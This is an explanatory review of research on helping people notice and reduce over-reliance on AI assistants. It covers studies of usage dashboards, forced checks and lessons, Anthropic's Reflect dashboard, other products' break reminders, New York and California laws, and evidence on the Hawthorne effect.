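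Pooled research also points in this direction. Monge Roffarello and De Russis (2023), in *Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-Control Tools*, reviewed 62 papers and found that these tools have a small to medium effect on the time people spend on distracting devices, sites and apps. Most papers that introduced a new tool focused on timers, lockouts and other ways to block or remove distractions, so the average effect is poor evidence that simply showing people their usage works. Nearly all the trials were also short and lacked control groups and later follow-ups, so regression to the mean may explain part of the effect.

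In *A Meta-analysis of Interventions for Problematic Smartphone and Social Media Usage*, Pham, Zimmermann and Somasundaram (2025) set out to compare strategies, from simple goals to digital nudges, and to find out which work for whom. Their conference abstract reports no results.

Another reason for caution is that these trials rely on volunteers. Allcott and colleagues recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and fewer than half of the eligible people agreed to take part. The benefits of limits and payments for reported addiction and well-being were two to three times as large among participants who had been more interested in restricting their use, or who had seemed more addicted, as among the rest. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day to social media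 use for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%. The brief suggests that governments could require regular prompts to set a limit, or default limits that people can turn off. Either measure would also reach people who don't have a self-control problem.

### Where the time goes

A fall in one app's use can overstate how much a person has changed. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people with time limits spent 22 minutes a day less on the six targeted apps but 12 minutes more on other phone apps. They also reported spending about 4 minutes more on the same services through other devices, a figure that relies on memory and was only marginally significant. The net fall was therefore about 6 minutes. People who were paid to cut back, by contrast, showed no detectable move to other apps and reported using the six targeted apps less on other devices too.

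Someone who wants to stop scrolling through Facebook may be happy to spend the time on a language course or a podcast, so moving to another app isn't necessarily a failure. People in both the limit and payment groups said that their phone use had come closer to what they wanted. Whether the shift helps depends on what people move to, which a count of minutes on the original app doesn't measure.

The problem would be worse for AI because several assistants can do the same job. If a dashboard or a limit led the manager to send 80 fewer messages to one assistant, she might send them to a competitor's, or to the one built into her office software. She would then ask for just as many verdicts and accept just as many wrong answers as before. But the first company's logs would show her use falling by a fifth, so if it tested its dashboard using only those logs, it would count her as a success.

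## Studies that tried to change people's reliance on AI

In three studies from 2026, researchers showed people how they were using AI. Many participants were surprised and some planned to change, but all three studies ended with the session, so they can't show whether anyone later relied on AI less. Other researchers have tried to change reliance with compulsory questions, lessons and written advice, and measured how people behaved. The clearest improvements came from teaching people how to use an assistant. In one trial, students who received such advice got better exam grades but also used the assistant more, so someone who only counted messages might have concluded that the advice had backfired.

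### Seeing how often one asks for a verdict

When the project manager asks the assistant whether she should take the job, she is using it as an "oracle", a term from Cheng and colleagues. Ancient Greeks went to oracles such as the one at Delphi for advice. The answers were ambiguous, so people had to work out what they meant, and could discover what they already wanted by doing so. A chatbot is available at any hour. Its answers are specific and confident and tend to agree with the person asking, so she has less to work out for herself.

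For each kind of request in the manager's example, their classification gives the assistant an oracle role if she wants a verdict and a different role if she wants help reaching one. An assistant that tells her whether her sister is angry is an "interpreter", and one that offers several readings of the message is a "contextualizer". The other pairs are evaluator and deliberator (for judging what is fair), decision-maker and strategist (for choosing what to do), and ghost-writer and editor (for writing to someone). Messages that don't ask for anything, such as "I am feeling sad", don't count, and neither do requests for business letters or fiction. Of the 140,834 messages in the participants' histories, 30,645 (22%) fit one of the eight roles.

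Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the messages using definitions and examples of each role. It was unreliable at identifying interpreter requests. Of 30 messages it put in this category, one human checker agreed with 9 and another with 14. Each checker agreed that 94 of the 120 messages labelled with one of the four oracle roles were oracle requests of some kind. About a fifth of the messages that a participant saw under "Tell me what to think or do" may therefore have belonged elsewhere, though the share would depend on the mix of requests in their history. Even so, 51 of the 52 participants accepted the results as accurate. Their acceptance suggests that the reports were believable, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy because nobody can check thousands of labels by eye.

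The tool's five screens started with people's topics, then broke down their requests for verdicts and for help by topic and over time, and ended with the most common roles on each side.

Before seeing any of this, participants had ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named AI's most frequent role, when random guesses among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked the decision-maker third, although it was the most common role, and the deliberator second, although it was the second least common. The survey's wording may explain part of this, because it described the deliberator as helping to "get more information to make a judgment", which could apply to many ordinary questions. Some people may therefore have accurately reported uses that the software didn't count.

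Participants then rated the report on a seven-point scale. They agreed strongly that they had learned something new (6.1 on average) and found it personally useful (6.0). They agreed less strongly (4.8) that it had made them think more carefully about how they use AI, the statement closest to a change in behaviour.

When Cheng and colleagues asked each person to describe one change they would make, 19 said they would use AI less as an oracle, 7 wanted to use AI more, 6 planned to share less personal information with it, and 6 intended to change nothing. Some of the 19 may have had no such plan until the researchers asked. Most of their plans were also vague. Sixteen talked about how they make decisions, for example by following their "gut instincts", which gives them no specific step to take the next time they use AI. Only three said they would interact with the AI differently.

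The report also didn't change people's reasons for asking AI. In the same study, 81% of participants said they turned to AI with personal questions because it was available when they needed it, and 65% because it was faster or easier than asking a person. One participant described using AI at work as "kind of unavoidable". Another asked AI to make decisions mainly when under stress, and a stressed person may not remember a chart they saw in a calmer week.

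### A dashboard for students and live bars for writers

*PromptMirror* (2026) describes a dashboard that researchers at the Technical University of Munich built for students. Students upload their chat histories and can explore them in four views. One shows when and how often they used AI. Another compares the emotional tone of their prompts with that of the replies. A third sorts their requests by purpose, such as technical, educational or creative, and a fourth displays recurring topics as word clouds. In a focus group held during the design, students said they would also value information about the quality of their conversations with AI, but none of the views shows whether an answer was correct.

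Twenty students explored their own histories of AI use in online sessions while describing their reactions aloud. Some noticed that the data didn't match how much they thought they relied on AI. They also discussed whether they could trust AI's answers, what other resources they could use and how to protect their privacy, and some set goals for using AI differently. Most found the dashboard easy and enjoyable to use. These reactions resemble those in the study by Cheng and colleagues, which makes it more likely that such displays surprise people. But students who agree to comment on charts of their AI use will probably find something to reflect on. Each student used the dashboard once, and TUM notes that the researchers did not measure lasting changes in behaviour.

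Both tools show people their AI use after the fact. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tested a display that people see while they write. They first measured how much an AI suggestion influences someone's writing. Forty-seven people read a short story by O. Henry and completed an analytical task and a creative task, with an AI suggestion on the screen for one of the two tasks. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a list of points for the creative task.

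One of their measures divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. If two texts use 100 different words between them and share 10, the score is 0.10. On the analytical task, the overlap with the AI's answer was 0.128 for people who saw it and 0.104 for people who didn't. The second score is above zero because people writing about the same story use some of the same words. Seeing the answer had a measurable but modest effect on people's choice of words, and it also affected the structure and tone of their writing. On the creative task, only the tone moved clearly closer to the AI's suggestion. This could be because a list of points leaves writers more freedom than a full answer, or because the tasks differed.

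All the suggestions were accurate, so people who borrowed from them were not over-relying on AI in the usual sense. Welzel and Vincent make this distinction and call what they measured "adoption".

For the second part of the study, the researchers built a text editor with a set of bars beside the page. Four students each wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, using any AI they liked and pasting the output they consulted into a side panel. The bars showed how closely the draft matched that output and moved as the students typed. One student tried to make the bars "go lower, like down, down". Another saw a bar jump after pasting in some text and found this helpful. A third was reassured that the bar for structure was lower than expected. The fourth looked at the panel and said, "I could rely more on it".

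The last two students reacted as Ben did in the earlier model, because the display showed that they were borrowing less than they had thought or less than they could safely borrow. Four people are far too few to show how common this reaction is, and no one wrote without the bars for comparison.

A lower bar doesn't necessarily mean less over-reliance, either. If an assistant gives the manager a wrong delivery date for an email to a supplier and she rewrites the sentence in her own words, the bar falls but the wrong date stays in the email. The bar rises if she copies a correct date along with the assistant's wording, although she has done nothing wrong. A student can lower the bars by thinking harder about the argument or by replacing words with synonyms, and the second is easier.

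### From surprise to different behaviour

Some of the 19 people who told Cheng and colleagues that they would ask for fewer verdicts probably did not do so, since people's behaviour tends to change less than their intentions.

Even a real change would be easy to miss. Suppose 10 of the 19 follow through, and each cuts their requests for verdicts by a quarter. If all 52 participants make about the same number of these requests, the total falls by about 5%. But participants' requests for verdicts had been growing 2.27-fold a year, or about 7% a month. Researchers who compared the month after the report with the month before would therefore see a small rise and might conclude that the report had failed.

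A trial would therefore need a control group of people who donate their histories but don't see a report until the end. It would also need to be much larger, with about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations, the average that Harkin and colleagues found when people kept their results to themselves.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. A fall in requests for verdicts is an obvious measure because the tool already counts these requests, but the count depends on how people phrase their questions. If the manager stops asking "Should I take the job?" and asks for her options instead, the software will record an improvement even if she still takes whichever option the assistant lists first.

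Relying less on AI would not be an improvement for everyone, either. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants how they would like AI to respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help with their thinking, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do. A better way to test over-reliance in the broader sense would be to record each person's preference at the start and check whether their later use moved closer to it.

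### Questions that make people stop and check

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes people think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested several with 214 people, who reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks in about an hour. For three of the tasks, the researchers planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step, and carried it into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, some participants only had to click "Proceed". Others had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed, say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, or do both. The researchers checked whether people's written feedback mentioned the errors.

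People who had to identify an assumption missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so the trial gives no clear evidence that either forced check is better than none. Participants nevertheless thought the what-if question was the more helpful of the two, which is a reason to be careful with favourable ratings of usage displays.

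Ghosh and colleagues also estimated how accurate people's feedback was after adjusting for their personal traits and for differences between the tasks, but this analysis makes the results harder to interpret. The order of the four groups reversed exactly, so the people who had identified assumptions appeared to do worse than those who had clicked "Proceed". The order of the tasks reversed too, so people seemed to give more accurate feedback when there was an error to find. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted analysis had accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the people who identified assumptions gave more accurate feedback than those who clicked "Proceed".

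Reflective questions produced no clear benefit in a smaller experiment. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) asked 108 people to make 20 decisions each about meals for managing diabetes. People answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of extra support, including reflective questions. Before the extra support, they followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of the 481 they had got wrong (42%).

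Eighteen of the participants then saw AI-written questions that prompted them to think critically about the suggestion. Their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they found the questions less easy and less useful than other participants found a plain explanation. Another 18 saw a chart comparing their own record on the task with the AI's. Of the six kinds of support, this is the closest to a usage display, although it showed people's performance rather than how much they used AI. The chart's effect on accuracy was uncertain. Chen and colleagues' summary lists it among the kinds of support that significantly improved accuracy, but the detailed result does not meet the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.092).

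Their results on trust are unclear too. They write that the reflective questions reduced trust in the AI, but their results table lists the drop for the chart instead. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect of either the questions or the chart. A company would also struggle to offer such a chart for everyday use, because it would need to know the right answers to the questions people ask.

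### Teaching people to use an assistant differently

Unlike a forced check, which appears whenever someone uses a particular tool, a lesson has to change what people do later without a reminder. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how chatbots work and why they make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

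| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% (difference could be chance) |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop seems to have made pupils more selective as well as more suspicious. Pupils who had not attended tended to do worse on a problem when they replaced a good prompt with their own, probably because they left out something important. Those who had attended could rewrite a good prompt without a similar drop in performance. A display that only made people warier of AI might leave them like the untrained pupils, who sometimes rejected things that would have helped.

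The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in how good they were at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers tested pupils only once, so the effect may not have lasted beyond two days. Clerc and colleagues also cite a less encouraging result from a 2025 school study by Puppart and Aru, in which a brief course on AI did not make students less likely to follow ChatGPT when it was wrong.

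Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI barely changed after the workshop, and those answers did not predict how pupils behaved or how well they did. Behaviour can therefore differ even when stated attitudes hardly change. This is a reason not to treat the studies of usage displays, which have evidence only about what people said, as evidence of what people do.

The strongest evidence that advice can improve people's use of AI comes from *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), which reports two randomised trials among about 300 economics and business students at a university in Chile. Gallegos built a ChatGPT-based assistant for their econometrics course. Before the midterm exam, a random third of the students received three messages encouraging them to use it. Before the final exam, a new random half received three emails about how to use it. The emails suggested treating the assistant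 as a tutor that explains its reasoning step by step, included prompts for generating practice questions, and encouraged students to check its answers.

| Effect compared with students who weren't sent the messages | Encouragement to use the assistant | Advice on how to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Share who used it | 11 points higher (from 51%) | 11 points higher (from 49%) |
| Average number of uses | 1.2 more (from 1.8) | 1.2 more (from 2.9) |
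| Rating of its usefulness, out of 10 | 0.5 higher (could be chance) | 1.4 higher |
| Exam grade, in standard deviations | 0.05 higher (could be chance) | 0.22 higher |

The advice raised the average final grade by about 0.21 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the share of students who passed rose from 65% to about 77%. Among the business students, whose exam had two parts, scores improved on open questions that required reasoning but showed no clear change on multiple-choice questions. Students who received the advice were also more likely to say they used the assistant mainly as a tutor.

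Both sets of messages increased use by almost the same amount, but only the advice clearly improved grades. A usage count could not have distinguished between them, and a display that persuaded students to cut back might have reduced the benefit. However, the contrast between the two trials is uncertain. Based on the published standard errors, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly this size between the two effects on grades (about 0.17). The final exam also mattered more to students, so they may have been more willing to change how they studied.

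The assistant didn't record individual use, so the figures on use come from surveys students filled in just before their exams. The final exam took place soon after the emails, and Gallegos did not follow students afterwards. The trial measured learning, which is different from catching an assistant's mistakes. A student could learn more econometrics and still accept wrong answers on other subjects.

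### Changing the assistant instead

A company can also change how its assistant behaves, rather than leaving it to users to change, as displays and lessons do. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them or a balanced one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 4.4% of messages to the balanced AI, about a fifth less than the 5.4% for the flattering AI and 5.5% for the challenging one. The trend over the three weeks did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no sign that the effect grew with practice.

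They also retrained four smaller models to give fewer verdicts and asked 198 people to compare the new responses with the old ones. People who were asked only which response they preferred chose the new one 46% of the time. Among people asked to imagine wanting to develop their own interpretation, this rose to 53%, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. Many people seem to like getting a verdict when they ask for one, even if they might regret the habit when they see a chart of their year. The researchers did not test whether people who use the retrained models go on to ask for fewer verdicts.

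### What a display would have to detect

A display might be able to detect when people aren't checking the AI's answers from how they work, even if it can't detect which answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues looked for such signs by using a browser extension to record their 77 participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. They used software to group similar sequences of actions, then compared these with the number of planted errors that ended up in each person's work. They found five patterns among people who over-relied more.

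| What more over-reliant people did | What their chat history would show |
|---|---|
| Started without reading the task carefully | Nothing |
| Copied and pasted whole sections with little editing | Nothing, unless the service also records copying |
| Went back to the assistant's answers repeatedly | Only any new messages they sent |
| Jumped to prominent parts of the page instead of specific passages | Nothing |
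| Doubted an answer and asked about it, but then accepted it | The question, but not what they did with the answer |

People who over-relied less on the assistant read the task closely at the start, checked its response and then worked more independently. They moved through the page in smaller steps and often edited what they had pasted.

These patterns are correlations from a laboratory study. Participants had a time limit, and the researchers made the tasks hard enough that people would need the assistant to finish. Someone who pastes whole sections under those conditions may be short of time or unsure of the subject, and a display that discouraged pasting wouldn't help with either. The patterns could also mislead in ordinary work. If the manager asks an assistant to format a table and pastes in the result unchanged, she may still have checked it at a glance.

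Follow-up questions can be hard to interpret, even though they appear in a chat history. In the French school, pupils who had attended the workshop asked more of them, and those who asked more after a poor prompt tended to write better answers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who over-relied more also asked follow-up questions when they had doubts, but the assistant's reply convinced them. A display that counted follow-up questions as a good sign would therefore have given favourable feedback to some of the people who went on to accept false information.

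Where people look to resolve their doubts seems to matter. If the manager asks the assistant whether it is sure about a delivery date, the assistant may repeat the mistake with more confidence. A prompt could suggest that she check the supplier's original email at that moment, when she already suspects a problem. The system would only have to recognise her doubt, without knowing whether the date was wrong. Liu and colleagues hope that such signs of doubt will eventually let designers step in only when someone needs help, but their study did not test whether such a prompt would work.

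## Usage reports and break reminders in AI products

The displays and reminders that AI companies have released need only basic information, such as a count of conversations, a list of topics or a timer. Companies mostly lack the information they would need to warn people just as they are about to accept a wrong answer. Anthropic's dashboard for Claude also asks people what they want to keep doing themselves, which comes close to addressing over-reliance in the broader sense. But people have to open a settings page to see it, and Anthropic profits when they keep using Claude.

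### Claude's dashboard

Anthropic released the dashboard, called Reflect, as a beta on 9 July 2026. When the project manager opens it, Claude goes through her recent chats and writes a short paragraph about her month. According to Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, she then sees her most active day, her peak hour, her total number of conversations and a chart of daily activity. A breakdown of her topics, with percentages, appears below these. She can look back over the past 3, 6 or 12 months.

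The total on Anthropic's dashboard counts conversations, not messages, so 60 messages about a user's sister in a single chat add one to it, while three quick questions about spreadsheet formulas in separate chats add three. The topic breakdown is headed "What you spent time on", but Anthropic had not been tracking time when it built the dashboard, so the percentages probably don't represent time spent.

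The recap can include sensitive or distressing topics, but it never lists them first or gives a count or percentage for them. Someone who opens the page at work may be glad of this. It could also hide what the manager would most benefit from seeing, because if Claude treats her questions about her sister as sensitive, the recap won't show how many she asked. The breakdown also doesn't separate requests for a verdict from requests for help reaching one, although Cheng and colleagues found that people were especially likely to under-report requests for a verdict.

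The dashboard also gives advice on four skills: delegation (what to hand over), description (giving Claude enough context), discernment (judging what comes back) and diligence (taking responsibility for how one uses AI). Each piece of advice pairs an observation from the person's chats with a next step. Anthropic's example of an observation is that someone often reworks email drafts in their own voice. Discernment is closest to avoiding over-reliance in the usual sense, but Claude can assess it only from the chat, which rarely shows whether someone checked an answer elsewhere.

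The dashboard also occasionally shows a question, such as what is "one thing you want to keep doing yourself" even if Claude would be faster. The manager might answer that she wants to write to her sister herself. She could then judge the next month's use by her own standard, which a count of conversations can't give her.

The recap leaves out incognito chats, conversations connected to a health app, and anything in Claude Cowork or Claude Code, which people use to give Claude longer tasks. Someone who delegates an afternoon of programming could therefore see less of it in the recap than of a few idle questions. In September, Anthropic began making Cowork's abilities available from every conversation (*Release notes*, 2026), which makes it less clear what the recap covers.

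The dashboard works only for people who have turned on memory, the feature that lets Claude draw on their earlier chats. Anthropic doesn't offer the dashboard on its Team and Enterprise plans, so the manager wouldn't get a recap for an account on her employer's plan. If she used a personal account for work, she might create a lasting summary of company information that her employer doesn't control, a problem that eWeek's *Anthropic Reflect Links Claude Memory to a New AI Usage Recap* describes.

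Since September, enterprise customers have been able to get a different kind of report, a beta feature that shows what a team uses Claude for, how much that use costs, where sessions run into trouble and which repeated tasks might be worth turning into shared skills. An employer could use the report to make a team more productive without learning whether anyone checks Claude's answers.

### Break reminders, quiet hours and the missing clock

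Reflect links to two optional controls that work during use, neither of which locks people out. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that a break reminder appears once a person's time with Claude that day reaches an amount they chose. They can stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. Quiet hours cover the days and times they choose. If they open Claude during quiet hours, they see a reminder that they set this time aside and have to select "Continue" or come back later.

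Quiet hours suit the manager's late-night questions better than a timer does, because she sees the notice before she types her first message. The notice also resembles the pause in the phone app "one sec", where the option to turn back seemed to have more effect than the message. But the manager will see the notice only if she has already decided that her evening use is a problem.

At launch, Anthropic's Reflect dashboard didn't show how much time people spent with Claude. In Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, said the company hadn't been tracking it, partly because the product team "didn't want to maximize" it. The worry is sensible because teams tend to pursue the numbers they track. But a break reminder can't work without measuring daily use, so Anthropic could evidently time people by launch,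 even though it didn't show them the total.

Soon after the launch, the tab for time spent still read "coming soon", according to Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard*. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November list no change to the recap. Jalloh (2026), in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*, reports that Reflect left beta on 24 November and is now in a "Wellbeing" section of the settings. Jalloh describes topics, times of use, suggestions and a button for deleting stored reflections, but does not mention time spent.

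### What other companies show

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, users see a message that they have been chatting for a while, along with a question about whether this is a good time for a break. Because OpenAI chooses when the reminder appears, it reaches people who would never look for a setting, but its timing can't be based on a limit users set themselves.

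In December 2025, OpenAI also released a yearly summary, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, for users in some countries. It gave people awards, a poem and a picture based on their chats. Like Claude's recap, it required memory to be on. Awards make a year of heavy use look like an achievement, so they are unlikely to make anyone reconsider it.

Parents get less detail about what their children ask. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT, but don't let them read the conversations. In March 2025, Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, began offering parents a weekly email with their teenager's average daily time and most-used characters. The email could show that a teenager spent two hours a day on the app, but not whether they were writing a story or asking a character what to do about a friend. Later that year,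 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with characters.

Google's Gemini keeps a list of past prompts that users can review and delete, but they have to find any patterns themselves. Microsoft gives employers a dashboard for Copilot, its workplace assistant, that estimates how many hours Copilot assisted staff. Microsoft calculates this from counts of what people did with Copilot and average time savings from its own research. The estimate therefore rises with use, whether or not a particular employee saved any time. People who already overestimate how much time AI saves, as the participants in the study by Yu and colleagues did, could take the estimate as confirmation.

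### Reminders that the law requires

New York and California require AI companions, which are chatbots that can sustain something like a personal relationship, to show users reminders. Both laws exempt some business and technical tools, so they may not cover a manager's spreadsheet assistant.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must do this at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law doesn't require the reminder to mention a break.

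California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires break reminders only for users the chatbot's operator knows are minors. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, the operator must by default remind these users that they should take a break and that the chatbot is artificial, not human. For users of any age, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.

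| Reminder | When it appears | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| New York | At the start, then at least every three hours | You are not communicating with a human |
| California, for known minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| ChatGPT | In long sessions, when OpenAI decides | You have been chatting a while; is this a good time for a break? |
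| Claude break reminder | After a daily amount of time the user chose | A nudge to take a break |
| Claude quiet hours | On opening Claude in hours the user chose | You set this time aside |

Neither state requires companies to show people their chatbot use. Most adults presumably know that they are talking to software, so few need New York's message to correct them, though it may still work as a reminder for someone absorbed in a conversation. A person who asks a companion for a verdict every evening, for 20 minutes at a time, would never reach the repeated reminder at three hours.

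### Helping people or keeping customers

Critics doubt that a company will do much to help people use its own product less. According to The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much*, TechCrunch argued that Reflect is "quietly selling you on AI", because a summary of everything Claude has done makes Claude seem indispensable. TechCrunch compared Reflect to Gmail Meter, a 2012 tool whose statistics showed people how much of their lives ran through Gmail.

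The advice can also tie people more closely to Claude. If the manager keeps explaining the same background, the dashboard may recommend storing it in a feature called a Project. This saves her typing, but makes switching to a rival assistant harder because it won't have that background. Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026) notes that the dashboard can also suggest uses a person hasn't tried yet.

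The dashboard includes a question about what the user wants to keep doing herself, with an option to talk it through with Claude. Axios calls it odd to use Claude to decide when not to use Claude. If the manager responds by asking whether she relies on it too much, she is asking for another judgment, this time from an assistant whose maker has a stake in the answer. Viewing the recap doesn't count towards her plan's usage limit, but a conversation started from one of its suggestions does.

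Anthropic replies that it never set out simply to reduce use. Linthicum told Engadget that the company wanted to improve people's skills, but "not in a way that encourages them to spend more time with it". The company hopes people will reach their goals faster and then leave Claude, or keep for themselves the things they want to think about.

A suggestion that leads to more use isn't necessarily bad for the user. In the trials by Gallegos, advice on how to use an assistant raised both students' use and their exam grades. Engadget's reviewer had asked Claude to track down statements by technology executives, and the dashboard recommended creating a fact-checking skill. The resulting template made Claude list a source for each claim and state its confidence, which the reviewer found helpful. This was a further use of Claude, but it made the answers easier to check if the reviewer opened the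 sources instead of trusting the stated confidence.

The critics' argument is stronger about keeping customers than about the number of messages. Anthropic pays for the computing behind every reply, so a subscriber on a flat fee costs it less if she sends fewer messages but keeps paying. A recap could reduce her use and still help the company keep her as a customer by making her feel in control. Many students in Zimmermann's study of phone tracking reported feeling in control, although their screen time stayed the same.

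Anthropic could address part of this criticism by publishing how often the dashboard recommends that users do a task themselves and how often it recommends another Claude feature. Its help page gives two examples of next steps, creating a skill and creating a project, and both are Claude features.

### What a company could report

Anthropic's announcement, help pages and release notes include no figures on what people did after seeing a recap. The easiest way to estimate the recap's effect would be to compare people who opened the dashboard with people who didn't, but that estimate could be badly wrong.

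Suppose 10% of users open their recap, mostly after an unusually busy month. They average 300 messages that month and 240 the next, while everyone else goes from 100 to 102. Much of the 60-message fall could be regression to the mean. If these users would have dropped to 246 anyway, the recap accounts for only 6 messages of the fall. The company could still accurately report that people who viewed their recap cut their use by a fifth while other people's use rose.

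The error could also go the other way. If keen new users open the page for tips, their use may already be growing, and the recap would seem to have encouraged it. Someone who turns on memory to see her recap also gets an assistant that can draw on more information about her, and she may use Claude more for that reason rather than because of the recap.

Giving a random half of users access to the dashboard would solve these problems, but the average effect would be tiny. In the example, users with access would average 115.8 messages a month and those without would average 116.4. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by the 10% who open the page gives the true effect, 6 fewer messages per person who opens it, as long as access changes nothing for people who never look. If monthly totals have a standard deviation of 150 messages, the company would need about a million people in each half for an 80%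 chance of detecting the difference.

Claude creates a recap only when someone visits the page, which allows a smaller test. Anthropic could show the recap immediately to a random half of first-time visitors and ask the rest to wait a month. Everyone in the comparison would have memory on and would have chosen to look, so the averages to compare would be 240 and 246. About 10,000 people in each half would be enough. The result would apply only to people who seek out a recap, but only those people get one now.

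Such a test should measure more than message counts. A better outcome would come from the user's answer to the dashboard's question, where she names something she wants to keep doing. If the manager wants to write to her sister unaided, researchers could check whether she asks Claude for fewer such messages than similar people who are still waiting for their recap. They would also have to ask whether she now gets them from another assistant. Anthropic would need her permission, because it has promised not to use the information in a person's reflection for any other purpose.

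## Does being studied change what people do?

A trial of a usage display has to record what people do, and people who know they are being recorded may behave differently before the display shows them anything. This is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. The studies at that factory are poor evidence for the effect, but being studied does change behaviour in some settings, usually slightly and briefly.

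### What happened at Hawthorne

Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in three departments of Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, where women assembled relays and wound coils, to see whether better light made them faster. Textbooks later reported that output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, supposedly because the women were responding to the attention. Nobody had formally analysed the data, and experts thought they no longer existed. Levitt and List found the data and concluded in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011) that the textbook descriptions were "entirely fictional".

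The engineers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so the women first worked under the new lighting on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays compared with the Saturday before. But Saturdays were always slow, and output rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same.

The slower changes are harder to interpret. During the first year, output climbed to about 10% above its starting level in all three rooms. The experiments then continued in only one room. Output there peaked at about 20% above its starting level, but output also rose in the other two rooms. Levitt and List estimate that output was 3 to 4% higher while experiments were under way. This difference disappeared when they compared days in the same room and month, so something other than the experiments may have caused it.

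### Four things a study does to people

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure the effect, all but one about health. Twelve found at least some evidence that taking part had changed behaviour, and five clearly found no difference. But the studies had little in common. In one, a memo announced that researchers were examining paramedics' records. In another, students received a questionnaire about alcohol, and in a third, doctors' consultations were audio-taped. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that researchers who use the term should explain what they mean by it.

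When they pooled the studies that counted how many people did something, being observed or knowing about the study made the behaviour about 21% more common. Answering questions made it about 7% more common, which is on the borderline of what chance could produce. (The review calls these figures odds ratios, but they match the ratios of the ordinary percentages in its tables.)

Suppose the project manager joins a four-week study of AI use. She signs a form that says researchers will log her messages, and she fills in a questionnaire about whether she lets AI make decisions for her. Each evening she writes down how often she asked for a verdict, and each week she receives a chart based on the log. If she starts asking for fewer verdicts, the reason could be knowing that she is observed, answering the questionnaire, keeping her own record or seeing the chart, and only the last is an effect of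 the display.

### Knowing that someone is watching

The clearest test of observation on its own is an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues (2013), described in *Hawthorne Effect with Transient Behavioral and Biochemical Changes*. They sent a random sample of electricity customers five postcards telling them, and then reminding them, that they were in a study of household electricity use. The postcards gave no feedback or advice, but these customers used 2.7% less electricity a month. The saving disappeared once the postcards stopped.

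That is slightly more than the 2.0% that home energy reports saved on average. A small fall in use after people join a study may therefore have nothing to do with the information the study gives them. The two figures come from different trials, so they don't show that postcards work better than reports. The postcard trial also can't fully separate the effect of being observed from the effect of being reminded, because each postcard made people think about electricity.

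Studies of hospital staff have found larger effects. In one intensive care study that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed, staff used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse secretly watched them, and on 45% when they knew they were being watched. The nurse recorded twice as many such occasions in the second period, though, so the counting method may have changed too. A study in another unit found smaller rises, from 47% to 55% and from 48% to 56%.

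People can also react to being studied when they don't know exactly what the researchers are interested in. Ten paediatricians agreed to have their consultations taped for what they thought was a study of communication. They prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 17% of viral cases when they were being taped and 46% when they weren't. McCambridge and colleagues think the way the researchers gathered the information probably biased the comparison.

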